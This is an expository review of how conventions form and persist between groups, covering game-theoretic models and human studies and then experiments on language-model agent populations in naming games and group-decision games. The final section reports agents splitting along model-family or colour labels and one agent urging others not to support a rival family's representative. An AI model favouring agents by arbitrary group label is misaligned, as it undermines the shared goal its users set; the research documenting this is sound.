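The two groups lose the same total amount, because every mixed meeting contains one member of each. The minority has a quarter as many people, so each of them loses four times as much as a majority member. The smaller the minority, the more the population average understates its members' losses. At q = 0.05 and e = 0.5, the population loses less than 5% of the possible bonus, but a minority member loses almost half of it.

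When markers are fixed, both conventions can last only if the average loss is below qδ. As we saw earlier, minority members do best to keep their convention only if e(1 − q) is below one half, and the average loss is 2q times e(1 − q) times δ. If the loss is above qδ, minority members gain by switching, and the second convention disappears along with the loss.

### What a second rule saves

The simulated agents in Ozaita and colleagues' study avoided nearly all of this loss by settling on a convention for mixed pairs. This requires one group to learn a second rule for outsiders, which the agents could do without penalty.

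Let k be the cost of a second convention, spread over all of a person's meetings. With k = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the payoffs are:

| | Minority member | Majority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| The minority learns the majority's convention | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| The majority learns the minority's convention | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| Everyone follows one convention | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

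The minority can adapt with less total effort, because fewer people have to learn. If the majority adapts instead, the effort of learning cancels the gain.

Minority members also have more incentive to learn. A minority member who learns the majority's convention gains e(1 − q)δ, or 0.2 per meeting, before subtracting k. A majority member who learns the minority's convention gains only eqδ, or 0.05. So if k is between 0.05 and 0.2, only minority members have a reason to learn. Once they have learned, everyone matches and the majority has nothing left to gain by learning, so the minority bears the whole burden.

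The majority also benefits from the minority's learning, since both partners gain from each extra match. The population gains from this learning as long as k is below 0.4, but minority members who consider just their own payoff learn only when k is below 0.2. When k is between 0.2 and 0.4, the majority could subsidize the learning, for example with free language lessons, and leave everyone better off.

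The usefulness of a second rule also depends on how accurately people read the marker that triggers it. If minority members misread one partner in ten, they still match in about 85% of their meetings, compared with 60% if they never adapt. Adapting would stop being worthwhile if they misread one partner in three, even if learning the second rule took no effort.

### Marked groups that seem to lose little

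Groups can also have visible markers without many conflicting conventions. Tucker, Ringen and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict*, studied the Masikoro, Mikea and Vezo of southwestern Madagascar, whom people associate with farming, foraging and fishing respectively. The three groups trade, intermarry and hold rituals together. The researchers asked people to sort photographs of strangers by ethnic group and by whom they would want to work with on an imagined paid job.

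People could tell the groups apart reliably, but they did not prefer partners from their own group. The groups' answers to a questionnaire about cultural knowledge differed relatively little. People also signalled their identity less at the market, where Tucker and colleagues had expected markers to be clearest because a person's dress might indicate what they had to sell. The markers therefore don't seem to help people avoid outsiders, and with so few cultural differences, people may lose little coordination by dealing with them. The researchers suggest that markers may have had a different function when the groups first formed.

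### When some people learn both conventions

The table above compares fixed arrangements, but learning a second convention can also change which conventions survive. *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Janssen, 1997) analyses a model in which agents can give up some payoff to be able to follow either convention. It assumes that each partner can recognise which conventions the other knows before they interact, as a good marker would allow.

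In their example, 100 researchers stand in a line, and each deals only with the two nearest on either side. Researchers 1 to 10 subscribe to an electronic network A and the other 90 to network B. A is better if both partners use it, but B works better with users of the other network:

| | Partner on A only | Partner on B only |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher on A only** | 10 | 4 |
| **Researcher on B only** | 7 | 8 |
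| **Researcher on both** | 10 − k | 8 − k |

Two researchers who both subscribe to A and B use A. Every year, each researcher chooses the subscription that would have had the highest payoff given everyone's choices the year before.

If k is below 0.5, the researchers near the border take both networks. Those on the A side soon drop B again, because all their neighbours can now use A. Researchers deeper in B's territory then take both, for the same reason the first ones did, and the border keeps moving until everyone uses only A. If k is above 2, nobody takes both. A researcher at the border then expects 7 from A and 7.5 from B, so B spreads.

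Both networks can survive at costs in between. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with k = 1, but at exactly that cost several researchers near the border are indifferent between two choices. If we repeat the calculation with k slightly higher or lower, A takes over. Both networks last when k is between 1.25 and 1.5, and B takes over above 1.5. This agrees with the article's general theorem, which puts the balance at k = 4/3 for these payoffs. Goyal and Janssen point out that this narrow range shrinks to a single value when the population is a continuum instead of 100 separate people.

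The second convention therefore disappeared in this example because it was easy to learn both. Outsiders who know only A, the better convention, no longer lose out when they meet people who know both, so soon nobody needs the other one. This depends on A being better. If the two conventions are equally good, researchers on both sides of the border face the same choices, and the border doesn't tend to move either way.

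When two people who know both conventions meet, it also matters which one they use. Goyal and Janssen assume that such a pair uses the better one, but note that two people from the same country who know several languages typically speak their native one. That habit keeps the minority's convention in use even after everyone in the minority has learned the majority's.

When everyone meets everyone, the two networks cannot coexist for long, whatever the value of k. Suppose we start from the same 10 and 90 researchers. If k is below about 0.3, everyone takes both networks and then drops B. If k is higher, everyone takes B.

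### Who adapts in the Peruvian Amazon

In all these calculations, chance or position determines who meets whom, so the size of a group largely decides who has to adapt. People who can choose their partners may be able to make the other side adapt. Bunce and McElreath gave this explanation for why the norms of the Matsigenka in Peru had changed little through work and trade with Mestizos but much more through school.

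They combined the answers to their fourteen questions into a single scale. On this scale, Matsigenka with no experience of Mestizos were 2.3 to 3.7 points away from the average Mestizo, depending on which Mestizos they compared. The estimated shift towards Mestizo norms was:

| Experience with Mestizos | Estimated shift | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wage labour only | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| Trade only | 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
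| School only | 3.0 | 2.1 to 4.1 |

The small shifts for workers and customers fit what the researchers heard about these relationships. A Mestizo who often hired Matsigenka field hands told Bunce, "I let them work in their own way". If he made demands, they got angry and left. Employers were competing for workers, so in this case a member of the larger group was the one who adapted. Schools were nearly full, so they did not need to compete for pupils.

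People who had attended Mestizo schools also had more contact with Mestizos overall, averaging about 12 years compared with 4 for workers who hadn't. That might explain part of the difference. But two Matsigenka who had worked among Mestizos for about 15 years without attending their schools still tended to hold more typically Matsigenka norms than nine people with similar contact that included school. Two people are too few to settle the matter.

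The interviews measured what people thought was right, not how they behaved. A worker could follow Mestizo customs on the job and Matsigenka customs at home, and Bunce and McElreath say their method cannot rule this out.

### Keeping a minority's convention when contact pays

Contact with outsiders can be so profitable that it threatens a minority's norms. *Sustainability of minority culture when inter-ethnic interaction is profitable* (McElreath and Bunce, 2018) models a minority and a majority whose members gain different amounts from coordinating with each other. The unequal gains represent unequal control of resources and bargaining power. In the absence of other processes, the minority's norms were easier to sustain when its own members could freely cross the boundary between the groups but members of the powerful majority could not.

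The Matsigenka village has a boundary of this kind. It lies inside a national park that Mestizos may enter only with a government permit, while its residents can leave to work, shop or study. In terms of the formulas above, such a boundary lets minority members choose how many mixed meetings to have, so they can have the ones that benefit them and still spend most of their time where their own convention is most common.

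Bell (2018) asked, in *The only way for minority cultural survival*, whether a boundary like this is the only way to preserve valued norms. Bunce's later model offers another way. It separates people who know both groups' norms into those who prefer their own group's norm and those who have come to prefer the majority's. Both types can coordinate with everyone, so unequal gains from dealing with outsiders no longer favour either. The outcome depends on whether people's attachment to their own norm outweighs the discomfort of often having to act against it.

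If the attachment is strong enough, the minority's norm can survive even when its members meet outsiders more often than each other. But the model covers only one generation, so it doesn't account for parents who might teach their children only the majority's norm.

Learning both conventions preserves the minority's norm in Bunce's model because the minority values that norm for its own sake. In Goyal and Janssen's model, learning both can eliminate a convention. The researchers choosing between networks care only about how well each one works, so they drop B once everyone they deal with can use A.

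### When the shared convention favours one group

A population can coordinate in every meeting and still treat its members unequally. In the bargaining model of Axtell, Epstein and Young, two agents divide 100 units, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the demands total 100 or less, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Agents remember what earlier partners demanded and usually choose the demand that would earn the most against those past demands.

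Without visible tags, agents tend towards equal shares in the long run. With tags, agents can learn to expect different demands from partners with different tags, even if the tags mean nothing at the start. One possible result is a custom in which agents with blue tags demand 70 from agents with red tags, who demand 30 in return.

The custom lasts because of the payoffs. A red who expects a demand of 70 in more than 40% of mixed meetings does better by asking for 30, which is safe, than for 50, which often leaves it with nothing. A blue who expects reds to ask for 30 more than 5/7 of the time, and for 50 otherwise, does best by asking for 70. Once the custom exists, a red who insists on 50 gets nothing instead of 30. No mixed meeting fails, so the loss formula gives zero, but blues get more than twice as much as reds.

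A group's size can affect whether it gets the larger or smaller share. O'Connor (2017), in *The cultural Red King effect*, simulated bargaining between groups and found that the minority tends to get less simply because its members meet the majority more often than majority members meet them. When the minority is a fifth of the population (q = 0.2), each of its members has four times as many mixed meetings as a majority member, and so learns from them faster. If modest demands are safest at first, the minority will learn to make them before the majority has learned much, and the majority can then learn to ask for more.

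A group can also gain by being unable to adapt. *Coordination and Culture* (Carvalho, 2010) models groups whose cultures make some actions taboo. Such restrictions can permanently end coordination between groups, even when it is possible and would benefit everyone. But a highly restrictive culture can also force outsiders to adapt, because its members cannot. For example, if some guests at a dinner can't eat pork and the others can eat anything, the host will probably cook without pork for everybody.

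People may also be punished for their differences. In *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities*, Winter and Zhang (2018) report a field experiment on reactions to norm violations in multiethnic German neighbourhoods. Native Germans were more active in sanctioning violations, and members of ethnic minorities were more likely to be sanctioned. The calculations above treat a mismatch as equally bad for both partners. If only one of them is also reprimanded, the burden of mixed meetings is shared even less evenly.

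### When groups want different things

So far, a group's only reason to prefer its own convention has been that its members already follow it. If they like the convention, they also lose something by giving it up. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) models two populations that prefer different behaviours, where people imitate successful members of their own population. In one version of the model, a person receives one bonus for doing what they prefer and another for matching their partner. Its example is a beach where some people like to wear swimsuits and others like to be naked, but everyone would rather not stand out.

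Acting on one's own taste earns a bonus t, and matching again earns a bonus δ. If t is larger than δ, each population does what it likes. If t is smaller, the result depends on the two populations' relative power and on how people behave at the start. Power can mean numbers, money or status. Usually both populations adopt the same norm. They keep separate norms only if they are about equally strong and begin with similar shares of people acting on their own preferences. The stronger side has an advantage, but the weaker side's behaviour can still become the norm if enough people follow it at the start.

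If everyone starts with the behaviour they prefer and meets partners at random, we can calculate how small a group can be and still keep its behaviour. Let q be the minority's share of the population. A minority member who keeps their behaviour gets t + δq, and one who switches gets δ(1 − q), so keeping it is better if t is larger than δ(1 − 2q). When t is a third of δ, the minority must make up more than a third of the population. This fits the simulations at that ratio, in which two groups of equal size could keep separate norms but an 80–20 split led to a single norm.

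### When are several conventions worth the loss?

If two conventions are equally good and nobody prefers either, one convention for everyone always does at least as well as two. Separate conventions can be worth keeping only if they bring some other benefit.

Tastes are one such benefit. We can return to the population with q = 0.2, e = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and k = 0.1, and compare two conventions with a single one, the majority's. Suppose that everyone gets a bonus t whenever they follow their own group's convention:

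- **t below 0.17:** everyone, including the minority, would do at least as well with one convention.
- **t from 0.17 to 0.25:** minority members do best to use their own convention among themselves and the majority's with outsiders. They are better off than with a single convention, and the majority is no worse off.
- **t from 0.25 to 0.4:** minority members would rather follow their own convention even with outsiders. They are still better off than with a single convention, but the majority loses more than they gain.
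- **t above 0.4:** minority members still don't adapt, but their gain now exceeds the majority's loss.

Individual choices do not always lead to the better arrangement. At e = 0.5, a minority member who switches alone is worse off even if t is zero, so the minority can stay stuck with a convention that none of its members especially likes.

Different circumstances can also justify different conventions. In the shape experiment of Efferson et al., players who matched on the same action earned 41 points in one subpopulation and 21 in the other, and players who mismatched earned 1. Suppose that members of the two subpopulations also met each other and never adapted. If everyone used the same action, half of them would get 41 and half 21, an average of 31. If each subpopulation used its own better action, the average would be 41 minus 40 times the share of mixed meetings. Separate conventions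 would therefore be better if fewer than a quarter of meetings were mixed.

Tucker and colleagues describe a similar case, a model by Boyd and Richerson in which people settle in two habitats, a rainy one suited to crops and a dry one suited to herding. Children first pick up the local accent. As adolescents, they learn from successful people with the same accent how to make a living. Accents therefore help newcomers' children learn the skills that work locally. If everyone made a living the same way, people in one of the habitats would be badly fed.

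The third benefit is that when a convention survives in one group, other groups can copy it if it proves better, as in Smaldino's simulations for the Cultural Evolution Society. They could not do so if everyone already followed the inferior norm.

Whether this justifies the loss depends on how likely the alternative is to prove useful. Suppose that the population loses 0.08 per meeting by keeping two conventions without adaptation, as in the first example, and that the rarer one might become better by 0.25 per match for the next 100 rounds. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of such a change is above 0.08/25, or about one in 300, per round. If the minority learns the majority's convention at k = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.02 per meeting and the chance only needs to be above about one in 1,250.

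Both figures are based on the assumption that a population with one convention could never rediscover the other and that everyone would switch to the other as soon as it became better. People sometimes do reinvent old customs, which makes keeping them less valuable. A large population may also take a long time to switch, especially if the better convention does badly while rare.

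## Do language models settle on one convention when no group labels are shown?

When people or simple learners mix freely, they tend to settle on one convention because the more common action has a higher payoff. Language-model agents might behave differently for two reasons. A model's parameters stay fixed during the game, so an agent can learn from earlier meetings only if its prompt contains a record of them. Models also have preferences from training that can favour one option even when the payoffs do not.

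### The first naming games with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with populations of agents that all used the same model. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. In the main version, 24 agents chose among ten letters of the alphabet. Each meeting had three steps:

1. The program picked two agents at random.
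2. Each agent received a prompt with the rules, the ten letters in a new random order and a record of its last five meetings.
3. Each agent chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

Agents were prompted to maximise their own points, with no mention of a wider population, but with each of the four models they came to use a single letter. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Agents also settled on one letter in populations of 200 and when choosing among 26 letters.

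Some letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were equivalent, and the favourites differed between models. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they always settled on A, which single agents already preferred by a wide margin.

A bias could also emerge through repeated meetings when single agents started with none. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked each about half the time in their first meeting. In the second, they almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, which still favoured neither letter. But in the third, an agent that had played M against a Q and then Q against an M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56%. Like any small majority, this preference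 can grow until everyone uses M.

The bias also affected which conventions could last. Some Llama 3.1 populations started with every agent using the weaker letter, and these switched to the stronger one without any outside push, so the weaker letter was not a convention for them. In other cases, a population switched only if a committed group kept using the other letter. The share of agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

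### Agreement without negotiation

A population can agree without forming a convention. If every agent would choose A on its own, they all match from the first meeting, but none chooses A because the others do. The Danes who mostly picked the restaurant "Odysseus" were in a similar position.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports signs of this in a naming game with twelve small models. Again, 24 agents chose among ten names. A convention counted as formed once 95% of the last 50 meetings had matched. Ten of the models formed conventions in most or all runs, and six did so after 50 meetings, the earliest possible moment. In the five of those six with complete records, each of the first 20 meetings was a match, always on the first name in the list. The agents had met fewer than two partners each on average by then,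 so they had hardly any experience to learn from.

All agents had seen the names in the same order, so they might have favoured the top of the list. To test this, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order. The same five models still converged on the same name as before, so the agents evidently shared a preference for the name itself. Agreement now took 75 to 129 meetings instead of being instant. The classical naming-game model, whose agents have no preferences, needed a median of 2,076.

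List order mattered more for other models. Qwen2.5-7B failed to converge in one of three runs with shuffled lists, and took 14 to 24 times as long in the other two. R1-Distill, the only model in the study trained to reason at length, settled on A when the order was fixed and on E when it was shuffled.

Models may also have read about naming games and reproduce the published result. Bin Tareaf cites Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, who argue that the evidence for emergent conventions cannot rule this out. Models that could name the experiment when asked did not behave differently in any consistent way, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

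Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. Phi-3 agents formed one in 90% of runs when the prompt described their persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. The shuffled test had only three runs per model. Every model was small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave differently.

### Larger groups are more predictable

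Running a model at every meeting would take too much computation for thousands of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each possible history, and simulated agents then looked up these probabilities. This was practical because an agent that remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories.

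In tests of four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", interaction in groups of 24 sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

Chance had less effect on which word won as populations grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations, 72% and 98% in the next two, and 100% in the largest. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

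In the simulations of Ozaita and colleagues, chance decided which convention each population reached, so two isolated populations often reached different ones. But two large, freely mixing populations of the same language model would usually reach the same convention, even without any contact.

Different models can still settle on different conventions. QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, so testing each model alone would not have revealed the difference. But the words came from a benchmark of social stereotypes, where models may lean unusually strongly one way, so chance might play a larger role with more neutral options.

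### Fixed partners and longer memories

In Centola and Baronchelli's experiments, groups whose members kept meeting the same four partners got stuck using several names. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found something similar with language models. They ran 432 simulations of 1,600 meetings each, in which 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents chose among ten letters on networks that gave each agent three fixed partners. The agents' first choices showed no clear preference for any letter.

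The number of letters in use fell quickly. After about 200 meetings, or 25 per agent, the median run had three or fewer left. But only a minority of runs had reached a single letter by meeting 400.

Later results depended on the network and on how many meetings each agent remembered. Half of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents. The other half, which the researchers called centralised, had longer paths and often tight local clusters.

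| Network | Meetings remembered | Matches at the end | Meetings until the number of letters settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The last column shows when the number of letters stopped changing, not when agents agreed. Centralised networks whose agents had long memories settled fastest, but on several letters. Each cluster quickly agreed on its own letter, and the agents' long memories made them slow to change. Agents that connected different clusters matched least often, because their partners used different letters.

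The agents mostly chose the letter that their partners had recently used. Copying their partners described their choices better than repeating whatever had been rewarded. The reward rule is closer to how Ozaita and colleagues' agents learn. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95% of 240 sampled situations, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model.

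Fixed partners were much less of an obstacle to agreement in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), which used the probabilities recorded by Flint and colleagues to simulate up to 100,000 agents on several kinds of network. For 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement, even when each agent had only four partners. Sparse networks slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve. Much of the difference from Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's simulations is probably because these agents had far more time and only two words to choose from, often with a strong bias towards one.

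The word a population settled on sometimes depended on which agents could meet. GPT-4o populations of 1,000 agents chose "she" over "he" in 95% of runs when everyone could meet everyone, but chose "he" in 71% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners. With 100,000 agents, every run produced "she" in the first setup and "he" in the second.

### Populations that stay undecided

The two exceptions among the 44 combinations were Llama 3.1 choosing between "young" and "old", and between "more" and "less". Small populations agreed on one word, but freely mixing populations above a certain size never did. Flint and colleagues' equations help explain why. For Llama 3.1, agreement on either "more" or "less" is unstable, so a population that comes close to agreeing on either word drifts away again.

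Because the agents met at random and remembered only five meetings, none of them could belong to a lasting group, so their disagreement was not a case of two groups keeping two conventions. Giving each agent four fixed partners led every "young"/"old" population to agree, but it helped with "more"/"less" in only 10% of runs, and only at the smallest population size. The benefit disappeared when the simulation kept reshuffling the partners, so for this model and these words, repeated meetings with the same partners made it easier to agree.

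De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied the classical game, in which agents keep lists of words, with 150 agents and one change. The model behind the listener answers yes or no to each word, so it can fail to recognise a word on its list or accept one that isn't there. If π is the chance of a yes to a word already on the list and φ the chance of a yes to a new word, their theory predicts agreement when

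3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

With φ = 0, this means that π must exceed one third, the same threshold as for forgetting names in the generalised naming game.

Phi-3 was an exception to the abstract's report that all three models always reached consensus. At the lowest temperature (temperature controls how random a model's output is), its agents accepted familiar words about 75% of the time, well above the threshold, but still had several words after 175,000 meetings. At the highest temperature they accepted only about 30%, below the threshold, yet agreed within about 10,000 meetings. The low-temperature agents had built up lists of around 30 words, which took a long time to clear. The formula covers only two words and fixed rates, so it poorly predicts how long agreement takes when lists are long.

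### Pairing agents with similar preferences

In all these studies, agents met at random or through a fixed network. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, instead used a program to pair agents according to their current preferences. Ten agents chose among ten nonsense labels, such as "sol" and "vel", for 200 rounds. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last three meetings, its last ten, or none.

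The first experiments paired agents at random within groups that used a single model. None of the 45 runs without a record ended in consensus. In their final state, 21% to 26% of all possible pairs had the same label, depending on the model, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Shared preferences therefore produced some agreement, but far from enough for a convention. With a record, all 90 runs reached consensus at some point, and 76 still had it in the final round. This is the clearest evidence that the agents learned from each other and did not just share a preference.

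Twelve of the 14 runs that did not end in consensus used Qwen2.5-14B, which gave a lot of weight to its latest meeting. When a record showed one label twice and then another once, it favoured the latest label in 92% of tests, compared with 25% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. A single mismatch could therefore disrupt an agreement, though Saab and Abdallah think this is only part of the explanation.

They then mixed four models: three agents each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B, and two each of Yi-1.5-6B and TinyLlama. After the first round, the program paired agents as follows:

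1. It read off how likely each agent had been to choose each label in the previous round.
2. It measured the distance between every two agents' probabilities.
3. It paired agents whose distance was below a threshold. Those without an eligible partner sat out the round.

Once groups have formed, this rule can keep them apart permanently. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and every agent is within 0.05 of the centre of its group. If the centres of two groups are more than 0.35 apart, none of their members can meet, so nothing brings the groups closer.

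Only 21 of 189 runs ended in consensus, and none kept it throughout the last 20 rounds. But similarity pairing did two things at once. It determined whom agents met, and it left many of them without a partner. The average round had only 2.8 pairs out of a possible five, and the longest time an agent spent without a partner averaged 133 rounds. Saab and Abdallah used two controls to separate these effects:

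| Pairing rule | Runs ending in consensus | Pairs of agents with the same label at the end, in runs with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Similar partners | 21 of 189 | 40% |
| Same participants, random partners | 31 of 189 | 51% |
| Same number of pairs, random participants and partners | 78 of 189 | 85% |

A third of the runs had no record of past meetings, and none of those reached consensus under any rule. Randomising the partners while keeping the same participants raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 31, and spreading the meetings more evenly raised it to 78. Most of the difference therefore came from leaving agents out rather than from matching them with similar partners.

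Pairing by similarity alone could still prevent agreement. In a third control, the program paired all ten agents in every round, choosing the arrangement that put the most similar agents together overall. None of the 27 runs reached consensus, even briefly. In all-Qwen2.5-32B groups, every agent also had a partner in every round. None of the 126 runs with a record and similarity pairing ever reached consensus, while every comparable run under the other pairing rules did.

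Saab and Abdallah also checked whether the program was just sorting agents by model. They subtracted each model's default label preferences before measuring similarity, and still no run reached consensus. The subtraction left even fewer pairs per round, so the comparison is not clean, but default preferences alone do not seem to explain the divisions. Deliberately pairing agents from different groups led to consensus in 14 of the 18 runs for which records exist.

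Sorting by similarity can therefore preserve several conventions without any visible label. The agents did not know which model their partner used or why the program had paired them. In McElreath and colleagues' model, a majority has no advantage if people meet only those with their own marker and the marker predicts behaviour perfectly. The program created nearly the same situation by using the agents' preferences directly, so it needed no marker to predict their behaviour.

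TinyLlama groups still reached consensus in 45 of 189 runs under similarity pairing, presumably because their preferences sometimes converged before the groups had drifted too far apart.

Saab and Abdallah also replaced the labels with answers to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Groups of six Qwen2.5-7B agents all agreed on the right answer in 8% of runs with similarity pairing and 14% with random pairing. They all agreed on a wrong answer in 18% of runs with similarity pairing and 28% with random pairing. Similarity pairing kept groups divided, which reduced agreement on both right and wrong answers, but about a third of the agents' final answers were correct with either kind of pairing.

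### Mixed groups that stayed divided

Some mixed groups stayed divided even when their members met freely. In another set of experiments, Saab and Abdallah gave agents a record of three meetings and combined models of different sizes and families, with three runs for each combination. With random pairing, the results were:

| Models in the group | Runs that ended in consensus | Runs that kept it for the last 20 rounds |
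|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, 14B and 7B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 14B and 7B, with TinyLlama | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 14B and 7B, with Yi | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 14B, with Yi and TinyLlama | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B, with Yi and TinyLlama | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Yi agents reached consensus among themselves in 17 of 18 runs with a record. The earlier mix of Yi, TinyLlama and two 7B Qwen models also often reached consensus with random partners. The problem was therefore with particular combinations, though three runs of each are too few to say much about any one of them.

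The last group in the table repeatedly ended with eight agents on "sol" and two, apparently the Yi agents, on "vel". The split persisted despite frequent contact. Under each of three pairing rules, Yi agents saw another model's agent use a different label about a thousand times, but switched to that label in the next round only 1.5% to 3% of the time. The other agents switched to a Yi agent's label 0.4% to 5.7% of the time.

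After seeing three past meetings that all used "sol", Yi favoured "sol" in only half of 30 tests, while every Qwen2.5 model favoured it every time. TinyLlama always followed a record of "sol" but never followed a record of "vel". A model that responds weakly to its partners' choices may still agree with copies of itself, because they start with similar preferences.

The second label persisted even though the payoffs favored dropping it. With random partners, an agent using "vel" could match only the other "vel" agent, or one partner in nine. If it alone had switched to "sol", it would have matched eight in nine. People or simple learners in such a small minority would have had a strong reason to switch.

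## What do visible labels do to groups of AI agents?

In the naming games described so far, agents never learned which model their partner used. Agents in working systems can often learn this from another agent's name, its instructions or a message header. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with this information in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The groups split along the model labels, even when the labels were false, and took longer to reach decisions.

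### Two games that call for one decision

The agents came from five families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of 9 combined three families, groups of 12 combined four, and groups of 25 combined all five. In half of the experiments each family had the same number of agents, and in the other half one family had more than the others.

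The groups played two games:

- In Leader Election, each agent votes for one agent, possibly itself. The group succeeds once a candidate has at least three quarters of the votes, which means 7 of 9, 9 of 12 or 19 of 25.
- In Exclusion, each agent names another agent to remove. An agent has to leave if about two thirds of those remaining name it. The group succeeds once no more agents are left than its smallest family had at the start, so a group of 12 with four equal families has to remove nine.

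Every round, each agent also wrote a short message and chose two agents to receive both the message and its vote. A group failed if it hadn't finished after 20 rounds, or 30 for Exclusion with 25 agents. All agents had the same goal, and none earned anything extra if a member of its own family won or survived.

The researchers varied only what the agents knew about each other:

1. **No labels.** Agents knew each other only by numbers, such as "agent_3".
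2. **True family names.** Each agent saw its own family and everyone else's.
3. **Shuffled family names.** Every agent had the name of a family to which it did not belong.
4. **Colours.** Words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names, again in a true and a shuffled version.

### Did agreement follow the labels?

To find out, Del Giudice and colleagues counted how often an agent's next vote matched the vote in a message it had just received. For example, if agent 1 wrote to agent 2 in five rounds, and agent 2's next vote matched agent 1's in three of them, the link from 1 to 2 has a weight of 3. An algorithm then divided the agents into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them.

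The researchers measured how closely these clusters matched the labels using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 if the two overlap only as much as chance would produce and 1 if they are identical. They ran each experiment 50 times. Each range below covers six experiments, one for each combination of group size and family mix.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
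|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | true families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

A group counted as split only if its clusters matched the labels and agents agreed at a higher rate with others who had the same label. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names met this standard, and none of the 12 without labels did.

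When the names were false, the clusters followed the false names. They also matched the true families in two experiments, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, giving every agent a wrong name forces all members of one true family to share a name, so some overlap with the true families was unavoidable.

Agents could not have learned a reputation for the colours in training, yet every experiment with colours also produced a split. In Exclusion, the clusters matched shuffled colours even more closely than shuffled family names. By contrast, people in the hat experiment of Ozaita and colleagues mostly ignored arbitrary colours.

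The agents seldom noticed that a label was false. When asked which model family they belonged to, agents without a label named the right one 35% of the time. Agents with a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time.

The agents also discussed the labels. In the groups of 12, no message mentioned a model family when there were no labels, but 32% to 62% did when the labels were true, depending on the game and the family mix. One Qwen agent with the label "Gpt" told another agent that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

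Del Giudice and colleagues found the same pattern after removing Gemma from the groups, and after giving all models the same randomness settings. So neither Gemma's presence nor differences in those settings explain the result.

However, the cluster score combines two kinds of behaviour. Agents may write mostly to others with the same label, and they may be more willing to vote as those agents do. If every agent voted for the same candidate throughout, the links would show only who wrote to whom, and the clusters could still match the labels.

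In a further test, votes also followed the labels. For groups of 12, the researchers calculated how likely each agent's model was to vote as each of the other agents did. On average, it was more likely to vote like agents with the same label, even when the labels were false. But some of this effect could come from sorting, since agents who mostly hear from their own group have more reason to vote alike.

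### What did the split cost?

Groups with labels succeeded less often and used more tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. The table compares groups without labels to groups with true family names.

| Game | Agents | Success | Average rounds | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
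| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
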